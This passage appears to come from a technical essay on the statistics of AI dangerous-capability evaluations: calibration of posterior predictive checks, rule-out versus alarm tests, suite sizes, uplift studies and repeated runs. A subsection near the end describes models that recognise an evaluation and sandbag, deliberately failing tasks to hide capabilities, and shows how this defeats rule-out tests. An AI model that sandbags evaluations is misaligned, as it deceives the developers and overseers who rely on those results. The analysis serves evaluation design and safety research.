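Gelman later debated this by email with the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and published the correspondence as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). People compare p-values with cutoffs because they expect to reject a true hypothesis no more often than the stated rate, and false ones as often as possible. Greenland objected that posterior predictive p-values don't meet this expectation, and he thought it irrelevant that they are legitimate probabilities in a Bayesian sense.

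He also read the first example the opposite way. If he expected a value within a few hundred of zero and got 500, he would suspect that someone had misrecorded the data by orders of magnitude, or that he had badly misunderstood the study. He would report the conflict rather than combine the prior with the data. Gelman's estimate of *θ* is sound only if the data model is right, and an observation this surprising is a reason to doubt that.

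Gelman replied that he knows in advance that nearly all his statistical models are false, so he has no use for a test that rejects true ones 5% of the time. He checks a model to learn where its predictions differ from the data, preferably with graphs, so he can improve it. On this view, a false model that predicts well should pass. He also rejected the charge that the p-values are uncalibrated. If the statistical model is right, a value of 0.4 means a 40% chance that the next data set will have a larger test quantity than the current one, and an analyst with enough replications could confirm this.

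Greenland proposed a compromise: that analysts always report a recalibrated check, or a comparison of the prior with the data, alongside the posterior predictive check. Gelman didn't object to reporting several checks but wouldn't accept it as a general requirement. He thought the choice of check should depend on what the analyst wants to predict. When data are grouped, a statistical model can predict new observations from existing groups very well and still fail on new groups, so an analyst interested in new groups should simulate them.

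This last point narrows the disagreement considerably for evaluations. If each AI model is a group and its attempts at tasks are the observations, a developer about to release a new AI model is interested in a new group. By Gelman's own principle, the relevant check is to simulate a new AI model from the trend, rather than further attempts by an AI model whose results are already in the fit.

A rule that acts automatically needs the calibration Greenland asks for. It has to return a yes or a no, and a developer who doesn't know how often the answer will be wrong has no basis for choosing the cutoff. Gelman concedes that controlling the rate of false rejection makes sense for some problems, although he had met none among the hundreds he had worked on. His approach is better suited to an earlier stage, when the developer is still looking for what is wrong with a forecast or a benchmark.

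### Greenland's two kinds of P-value

Greenland's *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* describes the two aims more generally. A divergence P-value describes how compatible one data set is with a hypothesis. It is calculated by measuring the distance between the two, for example with chi-squared distance, and locating that distance in a reference distribution. A decision P-value comes from a rule designed to limit false rejections and, within that limit, maximise power.

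Divergence and decision P-values often coincide, but their requirements differ. Greenland wants a divergence P-value to equal 1 when the data fit the hypothesis perfectly, and never to be higher for one hypothesis than for a broader one that contains it. Data can't be more compatible with "the rate is between 4% and 6%" than with "the rate is below 10%". Some decision P-values with optimal power violate this second condition.

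For the hypothesis that the true success rate is at most 10%, any score up to 10% fits perfectly, so the divergence P-value is 1. A weak AI model will therefore usually get a P-value of 1, which makes the distribution of P-values far from uniform. But the departure is towards high values, and Greenland notes that divergence P-values are still valid under mild conditions. They are conservative, so the test loses some power. In his example with an interval hypothesis, power falls from 80% to 71% if the analyst substitutes the divergence P-value.

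Greenland makes this claim about chi-squared distances and similar statistics that have a suitable reference distribution. It doesn't extend to posterior predictive p-values, which can be small too often as well as too rarely. It also fails if the analyst used the data to select the model. The p-value then still describes the distance between the data and the selected model, but Greenland warns that comparing it with a cutoff chosen beforehand can lead to error rates far above the nominal level.

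### How far a fixed cutoff can be wrong

Xiao-Li Meng proved in 1994 that if the prior and the statistical model are both right, a posterior predictive p-value falls at or below *a* with probability at most 2*a*. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson later proved the bound as part of a broader result.

Let *Q* be the p-value the analyst would compute if the true parameters were known. It is uniform when the discrepancy is continuous. The posterior predictive p-value *P* is the average of *Q* over the analyst's uncertainty about the parameters, given the data. Let *π* be the probability that *P* is at or below *a*. In those cases *P* averages at most *a*, so *Q* does too. But *Q* must also average at least *π*/2 in those cases, because that is the average of the lowest fraction *π* of a uniform variable's values. So *π*/2 is at most *a*, and *π* is at most 2*a*.

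Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson show that the bound is attainable, using the example of a particle that moves along a straight track and then around a loop. For *a* = 0.05, the track has length 0.9 and the loop has length 0.1. The particle travels a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and if it reaches the loop, it is equally likely to go round in either direction. The analyst sees where the particle stops but not which way it went, and uses the distance travelled as the discrepancy.

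Suppose the particle stops in the loop at position *x*, measured clockwise. If it went clockwise, it travelled *x*, and the p-value is 1 − *x*. If it went the other way, it travelled 1.9 − *x*, and the p-value is *x* − 0.9. The two directions are equally likely, so the posterior predictive p-value is the average of the two, which is 0.05 wherever the particle stopped. The particle reaches the loop 10% of the time, so a rule that acts when this p-value is 0.05 or lower rejects a true model 10% of the time.

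The same thing can happen whenever the meaning of "extreme" depends on something the analyst can't see. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson met the problem while looking for intruders on computer networks. Each record of network traffic shows a port number, which roughly indicates the type of service in use, but doesn't show which application produced the traffic. A port that is ordinary for one application may be rare for another. Too many small p-values can appear when some ports are unusual for every plausible application, the rarest of those ports differ from one application to another, and the data leave the application uncertain.

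In everyday statistical models the error tends to be in the other direction. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson observe that posterior predictive p-values seem very conservative in these models, and they could find no useful lower limit on the rate of rejection. In Gelman's first example, the p-value is virtually certain to lie between 0.48 and 0.52 if the prior and the data model are right, so a threshold of 0.05 would in practice never trigger action. The table shows what a developer can expect from that cutoff if the statistical model is true.

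| Statistic | Its distribution if the statistical model is true | How often it is at or below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| u-value | uniform | 5% |
| Divergence P-value, under mild conditions | uniform or shifted towards 1 | at most 5% |
| Posterior predictive p-value | centred on 0.5, no more spread out than a uniform one | between 0% and 10% |

These are rates of rejecting a true statistical model. They limit false alarms about AI models only if the statistical model describes AI models below the capability threshold. Many forecasts do not describe such models.

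### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to double the p-value, which makes it valid by Meng's bound. But doubling protects only against excess rejections. It makes the more common problem of too few rejections slightly worse, since a value stuck at 0.5 becomes stuck at 1. A developer who combines several checks may be able to avoid doubling. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson prove that Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of independent p-values, is conservative without doubling when it combines enough posterior predictive p-values with the same distribution. A developer who picks the smallest of several p-values still has to double it before correcting for the number of checks.

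Hjort and colleagues propose a more thorough repair. They simulate the distribution of the posterior predictive p-value by repeatedly drawing parameters from the prior, generating an artificial data set, and computing its p-value exactly as for the real data. The calibrated value is the share of artificial data sets whose p-value is no higher than the real one. It is uniform by construction if the prior and the statistical model are right. They argue that a posterior predictive p-value cannot be interpreted without this step, because 0.28 might be extremely surprising in one problem and 0.06 quite ordinary in another.

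The procedure needs two layers of simulation. With 1,000 artificial data sets and 1,000 replicates for each, the analyst simulates a million data sets and, in general, fits the statistical model 1,000 times. Even 1,000 replicates may be too few, because a p-value near 0.5 estimated from them has a standard error of 0.016, nearly as large as the whole variation in Gelman's first example. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 250,000 replicates for each data set. Hjort and colleagues avoid some of this work where they can derive an exact formula.

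The calibrated value also depends on the prior, even when the original value hardly does. Hjort and colleagues consider this correct, because they want to test the prior and the data model together. A developer therefore needs a prior that seriously describes what AI models are like, not a placeholder with a scale of 100. An improper flat prior, which spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range, can't generate artificial data sets at all. Recalibration also leaves the ranking of data sets unchanged, so it shows where the cutoff should go but can't make a discrepancy sensitive to features of the data it doesn't measure.

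Another option is to fit the statistical model to one part of the data and check it against the rest. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, note that this avoids using the same data twice and gives calibrated p-values under standard regularity conditions. However, it leaves less data for both fitting and checking, which can lower the power to detect a bad model.

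Dutta and Moran extend the idea to generative models, which produce artificial data from hidden variables. They use one part of the data to fit the model, one to learn how the hidden variables are distributed and one for the check. In 500 simulated trials, the p-values were approximately uniform even when the fitted model assumed the wrong distribution for the hidden variables. When they instead generated each replicate from the hidden variables of a particular observed case, the p-values were not uniform. The analyst therefore needs the right kind of replicate as well as held-out data.

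Leaving out one observation at a time wastes less data. The analyst predicts each observation from all the others and records where it falls in its predictive distribution. These positions should be close to uniform, but they depend on one another because each observation helps predict all the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence is not negligible in finite samples and grows with the complexity of the statistical model. Standard tests that ignore it reject less often than their nominal rate. Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that account for the dependence, one of which handles discrete data.

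The analyst can also choose a test statistic that doesn't have the problem. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value under the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, uses the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted model, and proves that the posterior predictive p-value then becomes uniform as the sample grows. In her simulations it was close to uniform with only ten observations if the prior was reasonable. When a bad prior was combined with one of her two ways of estimating the parameters, small samples gave too many low p-values, but this distortion had largely gone by 100 observations. The proof covers continuous measurements, so the test might suit the time an AI model takes to finish a task, but not a suite of pass-or-fail results.

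### Forecasting a new AI model's score

In an invented example with the suite of 50 tasks, a developer fits a trend to earlier AI models and forecasts that the next one will pass about 4% of tasks. The developer expresses the uncertainty in this forecast with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, that carries as much information as 2 successes in 50 attempts. The new model then passes 7 tasks, or 14%.

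If the developer checks this score against the forecast as it stood before the test, the chance of 7 or more successes is 3.2%. Tesso and Vehtari describe checks of this kind, in which each forecast uses only earlier data, as free of the double use of data. If the developer instead updates the forecast with the new score and then computes a posterior predictive p-value, the forecast is centred on 9% and the p-value rises to 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.05, the original forecast triggers the rule at 7 successes and the updated one only at 15. An AI model with a true success rate of 20% would trigger the rule 90% of the time under the original forecast and 6% of the time under the updated one.

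A looser statistical model would be worse still. If the developer gave the new AI model its own success rate with a flat prior and no link to the trend, the posterior predictive p-value would be 0.62 for 5 successes, 0.55 for 20 and 0.52 for 40, so even an AI model that passed 80% of the dangerous tasks would show no sign of misfit.

Leaving the new score out of the fit gives the stated error rate only if the forecast fully accounts for uncertainty. A developer who treated the 4% as exact would use the binomial distribution and set the cutoff at 5 successes, expecting to reject a correct forecast 4.9% of the time. Under the wider distribution that reflects what the developer knows, 5 or more successes occur 10.7% of the time. Forecasts based on a few earlier AI models are especially prone to this problem.

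Even a perfectly calibrated forecast check doesn't test whether the new AI model is below the capability threshold, and neither does ranking it against earlier models. The table compares the check's p-value with the binomial p-value for the example and for a second AI model, whose forecast is centred on 20% with the same weight of evidence.

| Forecast | Score | p-value against the forecast | p-value against a true rate of at most 10% |
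|---|---|---|---|
| about 4% | 7 of 50 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| about 20% | 10 of 50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The first AI model's results are surprising, but they are weak evidence that it exceeds the threshold. The second model's results match the forecast exactly but are much stronger evidence of danger. A developer who relied on misfit alone would stop the first model and release the second.

### Sending misfit to human review

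A natural design is to let only a calibrated statistic trigger action automatically and to send cases of misfit to a person. In the example, 10 successes would trigger escalation automatically, and a score that was surprising under the forecast would go to a reviewer. The reviewer could read transcripts, look at which tasks produced the surprise and decide whether the forecast or the AI model deserves more attention. Greenland (2023), in *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, similarly describes P-values in general as only preliminary checks for something out of line with the assumptions.

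With the 4% forecast, the design works fairly well. The automatic rule catches an AI model with a true success rate of 20% only 56% of the time, but another 34% of the time the model scores between 7 and 9 and goes to review. If reviewers escalated half of those cases, the overall detection rate would rise to 73%. The reviews add little work because an AI model with a true rate of 5% reaches 7 successes only about 1% of the time.

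With the 20% forecast, review adds almost nothing. A score must be at least 18 to be surprising at the 5% level, and an AI model with a true rate of 20% reaches 18 less than 1% of the time. A score that high would already have triggered the automatic rule. The better the developer predicts that an AI model will be dangerous, the less the misfit route contributes, so it can't make up for low power in the calibrated test.

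An uncalibrated measure of misfit is also an unreliable way to allocate reviewers' time. Suppose the developer runs 40 posterior predictive checks on each release and refers every value at or below 0.05. If all the statistical models are right, Meng's bound allows an average of up to four referrals per release, but if the values are stuck near 0.5 there will be none. Reviewers who get no referrals could easily conclude that the forecasts are good. The developer can test whether the checks detect a known fault by running them on artificial data that contains it and counting the referrals, which takes much less computation than full calibration.

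Ordinary chi-squared checks also miss results that fit too well, because they flag only those that fit too badly. Greenland recalls that the statistician R. A. Fisher found that Gregor Mendel's data on inheritance agreed with Mendel's theory too closely to be credible. In an evaluation, an analyst who tries several trend curves and keeps the one closest to the new score will also get a fit that is too good. If the analyst has recorded the candidate curves and how the choice was made, simulating the whole selection process gives the right reference distribution. Otherwise, the best a reviewer can do is look for suspiciously small distances as well as large ones.

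The design also has to specify what reviewers may do. If they can only add escalations, the rate of missed dangers can't rise, and the false alarm rate rises by at most the share of harmless AI models that they wrongly escalate. If they can also cancel automatic alarms, the calibrated test still limits the false alarms it causes, but its power no longer guarantees a limit on missed dangers, because these also depend on the reviewers' judgement, which has no known error rate either.

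Misfit is most useful for checking the assumptions of the calibrated test. In the earlier suite of ten groups of five near-copies, the binomial calculation badly understated the false alarm rate. If an AI model passes every task in two groups and no others, the chi-squared distance between the groups is 50, compared with about 9 if the ten successes were scattered at random. Randomly shuffling the ten successes among the 50 tasks would fill exactly two groups only about four times in a billion, so this measure of misfit also has a valid p-value. The developer should therefore not trust the binomial p-value of 0.0245 for ten successes.

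The developer would then need either a better suite or the stricter cutoff of 20 successes. Choosing a cutoff after seeing the score invalidates the guarantee, so it is safer to run the grouping check on results from earlier AI models before testing the new one.

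## Testing for danger and testing for safety

A developer who trusts the binomial test's assumptions must still choose the null hypothesis. The test used so far treats the model as safe unless the results show that its true success rate is above 10%. A rule-out test takes a true rate of 10% or more as its null hypothesis, so it treats the model as dangerous unless the results show that the rate is below 10%. On the same 50 tasks, the two tests have very different cutoffs and protect against different errors.

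### Why the absence of an alarm is weak evidence

The test used so far, which can be called the alarm test, is triggered by ten or more successes. It limits how often the developer stops a harmless model but not how often a dangerous one passes.

A smaller suite makes this worse. With five tasks, the cutoff at the 5% level is three successes, and a model with a true success rate of 20% stays below it 94% of the time, compared with 44% for 50 tasks. If the developer treated the absence of an alarm as permission to release, it could make a dangerous model more likely to pass by testing it on fewer tasks.

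The problem also affects large suites. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when an AI system completes a task, this shows conclusively that it has the capability. Failures don't set an upper bound on its capabilities in the same way. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) calls the claim that a model won't be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions "a really hard claim to support".

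### The rule-out test on 50 tasks

In a rule-out test, low scores count against the null hypothesis, so the p-value is the probability of a score at least as low as the observed one if the true success rate is exactly 10%. The p-value is 0.005 for no successes, 0.034 for one and 0.11 for two. At the 5% level, the developer may therefore release the model only if it succeeds on at most one task.

A model with a true rate exactly at the 10% threshold passes the rule-out test 3.4% of the time, and one at 15% passes 0.3% of the time. But the test also often fails harmless models. A model with a true rate of 2% passes 74% of the time, and one at 5% passes only 28% of the time.

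The incentive to test less also disappears. A model at the threshold would fail all 28 tasks in a 28-task suite 5.2% of the time, so even failing every task would not be enough for release at the 5% level. The smallest usable suite has 29 tasks. Above that size, more tasks generally give a harmless model a better chance of being cleared for release.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat negative findings as a one-sided test of this kind in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed on the website of the machine learning conference ICML. They ask when an evaluator who observes *k* successes in *n* independent trials may conclude that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves, and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the capability is truly absent. They also apply their tests to published evaluations,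 and conclude that several widely cited reports of an absent capability are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. In the extreme case, a suite can be so small that no score would have supported the conclusion, as with the 28 tasks.

### Scores from two to nine

The two tests leave a wide range of scores, from two to nine, that are too high to rule out danger and too low to establish it. The table shows how often each outcome occurs.

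| True success rate | Danger ruled out (0 or 1) | Neither (2 to 9) | Danger established (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 28% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 94% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

For models near the threshold, the middle column is almost the only one that matters, so a complete rule has to state what the developer does there. If the developer releases models in that range, a model at 20% is released 44% of the time, and if it holds them back, a model at 5% is withheld 72% of the time. A framework that specifies only the alarm allows release across the whole middle range by default, perhaps unintentionally.

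Scores in this range are inconclusive at the chosen error rates but still informative. Nine successes are 56 times as probable from a model with a 10% success rate as from one with a 5% rate, while two successes are about three times as probable from the model with the 5% rate. A developer could therefore reasonably send models scoring in the upper part of the range to expert red-teaming and those in the lower part to further automated testing.

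With more tasks, an evaluation can reliably pass models whose success rates are closer to the danger threshold. If a suite has 89 tasks and permits release at up to four successes, a model at the threshold has just under a 5% chance of passing, while a model with a true success rate of 2% passes about 97% of the time. Passing a model with a 5% success rate that reliably, with the same protection against missed dangers, would take about 300 tasks.

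The developer can also plan the extra tasks as a second stage. Suppose it releases the model if it succeeds on at most one of 50 tasks, draws 50 new tasks if it succeeds on two to four, and then releases it if the total is at most four in 100. A model at the threshold passes under this rule 4.8% of the time. A model with a 2% success rate passes 96% of the time and takes 63 tasks on average, because it usually passes at the first stage. The developer has to set the rule before running the first batch. If it instead improvises a second chance by applying the original cutoff to 50 new tasks alone, a model at the threshold passes one of the two batches 6.6% of the time.

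### When no task succeeds

For rare but severe capabilities, developers usually report that nothing dangerous happened at all. The strength of such a result follows from the calculation behind Zhu and Chang's bound on their false alarm rate. For *n* independent trials without a success, solving $(1-r)^n = a$ for the true success rate *r* gives an upper bound:

$$r_{\text{max}} = 1 - a^{1/n}.$$

Any true rate above $r_{\text{max}}$ would produce a clean result less than a fraction *a* of the time. At the 5% level, this bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 50 tasks, the exact bound is 5.8%. One success raises it to 9.1%, which is still under the threshold, and two raise it to 12.1%, which is over, so the rule-out test allows at most one success.

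Much lower thresholds need much larger suites. To rule out a true rate of 1% at the 5% level, a developer needs at least 299 trials without a success. A single success then blocks release, so a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the threshold.

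Requiring zero successes keeps the suite small but makes harmless models more likely to fail. A design with about 1,950 trials that allows up to 12 successes gives the same protection against passing a model with a true rate of 1%, and it passes a model with a true rate of 0.5% roughly four times in five. Anyone proposing a 1% threshold should probably work out the cost of both designs before publishing it.

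Dependence between trials is more dangerous here than in the alarm test. In the earlier suite of ten groups of five near-copies, a model at the threshold fails every group 35% of the time, so the missed danger rate is about ten times the nominal 3.4%. This suite could never rule out a 10% rate, because it contains only ten independent trials and the test needs 29. Repeated attempts create the same problem. Six attempts at each of 50 tasks make 300 attempts, but if the model always passes or always fails a given task, the bound on its rate over the population of tasks is still 5.8%.

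Kaur gives an example in which the unit of analysis matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so a claim about deployment depends on the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the card.

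### How far a clean result should move belief

A clean result can also be measured by how much it changes the odds between two specific hypotheses. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate *p* with an acceptable rate half as large. After *n* trials without a harmful output, the odds on the elevated rate are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

A value near 1 means the clean result gives the evaluator almost no information. AdvBench, a widely used suite of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the factor is 0.77. The table gives some of the sample sizes she calculates.

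| What a clean result has to achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The middle row is the rule-out test. The other rows depend on the alternative she chose, a rate of 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 1%. If the alternative were a model that never produces harmful output, cutting the odds of a 1% rate tenfold would take 230 clean trials instead of 458. Anyone who reports such a factor therefore has to state both hypotheses.

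Kaur derives two theorems from the formula, given a required change in the odds and a maximum feasible number of trials. Above a certain harm rate, a feasible number of clean trials can meet the requirement, but below that rate no feasible benchmark can, however varied its prompts. With a maximum of 100,000 trials and a requirement only to halve the odds, that rate is about 0.0014%. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related category falls below it, since the base rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

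Both theorems assume that the trials are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. The scoring rule determines which events count. If graders also record borderline outputs, or partial progress towards a dangerous goal, the rate rises and a smaller suite can provide useful information about it. But the developer has then ruled out a different event, and must argue separately that a model which rarely makes partial progress also rarely succeeds.

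Clean results can still be useful for ruling out an elevated rate of 1%, since seven of the eight suites she examined have at least the 299 prompts the test needs. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time.

She also finds that when the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results are evidence of safety, because a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials. A single harmful output counts as evidence of danger once the elevated rate falls below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result below 0.13%.

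### Audits that choose their own cases

Human red-teamers follow up whatever looks promising instead of drawing tasks at random, so their failures and successes are weak evidence of an average rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a search can establish. The paper is about reliability, and it defines a "failure mode" as a sufficiently common type of input on which the system's average score is below a required level.

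The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses. Under the "model's null", no failure mode exists, so rejecting it shows that the system is flawed. Under the "auditor's null", the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a fixed budget of cases and keep testing it from then on. Rejecting this null means that the system has passed this particular audit. Evidence against each null accumulates as an e-value, and the audit ends when either e-value reaches 20, which limits the error rate to 5% however the auditor chose the cases.

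The two null hypotheses together cover every possible success rate on the 50 random tasks, but they don't cover every possibility in an adaptive audit. If a failure mode exists and the auditor is too weak to find it, both hypotheses are false, and the system can correctly pass the audit despite being flawed. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes as the budget grows, provided that the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists. That is a large assumption to make about a team of human experts.

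Their simulations degraded a simulated system's chemistry answers on a set of difficult science questions. An auditor who knew where the fault lay needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to prove it, but auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed it, and the flawed system frequently passed. The researchers note that these passes were mathematically correct but that readers could easily mistake them for evidence of a robust system. Some audits ended without rejecting either hypothesis.

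They also prove that an audit can fail a system early but can't pass one early. Before the budget is spent, no valid procedure passes a deserving system more often than the permitted error rate, because a run of good results never rules out a failure that the auditor hasn't found yet. The fixed suite has a mild form of this asymmetry. The alarm test is decided as soon as the model succeeds on a tenth task, but the developer can't know that the model has passed the rule-out test until the model has attempted at least 49 of the 50 tasks.

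### Studies of uplift

The same choice of null hypothesis arises in uplift studies, which measure how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm. These studies usually compare participants who have the model with others who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The conventional null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference, so a small study will tend to find "no significant difference" even if the model does help.

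In a hypothetical study with 50 people in each group, two people succeed without the model and four succeed with it. The p-value is 0.68, far from statistically significant. But the best estimate is that the model doubles the success rate, and an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound is an eightfold increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If the developer uses that threshold, this study hasn't ruled out an increase that large. Ruling it out with the same success rates would take about 115 people in each group.

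*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing for results that aren't significant. In its usual form, two one-sided tests, the researcher sets limits on either side of "no effect" and tries to reject both an effect at or above the upper limit and an effect at or below the lower one. If both are rejected, the effect is small enough to ignore. A developer concerned only with misuse needs just the upper test, which is a rule-out test for uplift, because making attackers less competent would not be a reason to withhold a model.

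*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses the opposite default. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study compared the plans of people who used the model with those of people who did not, and also compared participants' own plans before and after they revised them with the model. It counts uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement in both comparisons is statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing and is at least 10% of the scale.

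By that standard, only the radiological plans showed material uplift, but the standard is demanding. If the true improvement on a measure were exactly 10% of the scale, the observed improvement would fall short of 10% about half the time in each comparison. It would therefore reach 10% in both comparisons only between a quarter and half of the time, before any significance test. Having many measures raises the chance of detecting uplift somewhere, but the study doesn't report an equivalence test that would put an upper limit on uplift in the other domains.

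After the radiological result, Amazon added safeguards and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Effective safeguards would tend to produce this result, but under a rule that requires proof of uplift, so would a weaker or noisier retest. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier RAND study, which compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without a language model and reported a p-value of 0.64. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

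### Weak elicitation and models that recognise the test

The main objection to statistical rule-outs is that the measured success rate may not reflect the real danger. A success rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, so every bound above covers only the procedure used, and an attacker may use a better one. The tasks are also substitutes for the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps with a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

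Suppose the tester's methods bring out only half the success rate a skilled attacker would achieve. A model that would succeed at 10% of tasks in the attacker's hands then succeeds at 5% in the test, and it passes the rule-out test 28% of the time instead of 3.4%. To restore the protection, the developer has to rule out a measured rate of 5%. That takes 59 trials with no successes, so even a score of zero on the suite of 50 would not be enough.

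*Safety Cases* (2024) calls for such a margin in what it terms inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to do serious harm. It does so because someone may later improve a released model with scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. A large margin can cover such improvements, but it gets harder to show as models become more capable. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities, and the developer would then have to rely on safeguards instead.

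Evaluators should base the size of the margin on measurements. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model that has the capability and recording how often the procedure detects it. She adds that the evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure raises a finding against an acceptable model. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing divides the odds of danger by nine. A fixed benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to reduce the odds as much. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, finding nothing would divide the odds by only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses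 to earlier ones.

The control has its own sampling error. If a procedure reveals the capability in nine of ten independent campaigns against the reference model, its estimated success rate is 90%, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 61%. Two campaigns against a new model would both fail 1% of the time at the estimated rate if it had the capability, but 16% of the time at the lower bound. At the lower bound, the developer would need four failed campaigns to rule out the capability at the 5% level.

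A model that recognises the test is a harder case. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform during an evaluation, which conceals dangerous capabilities that may appear after release. The attempts are then no longer independent, because they share a common cause of failure. If a model at the capability threshold has a 20% chance of recognising the suite and failing every task on purpose, it passes the rule-out test 23% of the time. Even with a suite of 5,000 tasks, it would still pass at least 20% of the time.

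Kaur generalizes this argument. If the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy produces all the evidence from the evaluation. The evidence then can't reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy does, however many sources the developer combines. A positive control doesn't solve the problem. If the reference model does its best and the new model doesn't, the control makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is for the new model.

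This objection applies almost entirely to negative findings. A model can deliberately fail a task it is able to do, but it can pass one beyond its ability only through a lucky guess or faulty scoring. Ten successes in 50 tasks therefore mean much the same whether or not the model recognised the test, while zero successes are good evidence of inability only if the developer has separate evidence that the model was trying. Such evidence is rarely public. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models with the capability in question, but almost none report how often their procedures detect it.

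## Several runs before one decision

Developers who doubt a single score often run the suite again. They can then pool all the attempts into one estimate of the success rate and compare it with one cutoff, or apply a cutoff to each run separately and combine the results, for example by escalating if any run exceeds it. Pooling usually gives lower error rates from the same data, but the value of extra runs depends heavily on whether they use new tasks.

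### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

A score varies for two reasons. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the result depends on which ones the developer happens to draw, and a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of passing task *i*. The between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of $p_i$ over the population of tasks. The within-task variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of one pass-or-fail attempt at a given task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score over *n* tasks, with *T* attempts at each, as

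$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total variance, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. It is 1 if the model always passes or always fails any given task, and 0 if every task is equally hard for it. Putting $\rho$ into the formula shows that *nT* attempts carry as much information as

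$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 tasks, five attempts at each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 250 attempts are worth 250/3, or about 83. More repeats would not help much, because the effective number can never exceed $n/\rho$, which is 100 here. For a model at the 10% threshold, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with one attempt per task, 3.3 with five and 3.0 with an unlimited number. With 250 different tasks it would be 1.9.

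The cutoff has to account for the correlation between attempts at the same task. If the 250 attempts were independent, the alarm test at the 5% level would trigger at 34 successes. But if they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a model at the threshold reaches 34 successes about 15% of the time. To keep the test at the 5% level, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to 40. The test would then detect a model with a true success rate of 20% about 83% of the time. A single run would detect it 56% of the time, and 250 different tasks would detect it over 99% of the time.

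This mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues print a standard error formula that treats all the attempts as independent, which contradicts their own decomposition. They made 64 attempts at each of 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the faulty formula would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 percentage points, but they report ±8.7 points, which agrees with the decomposition.

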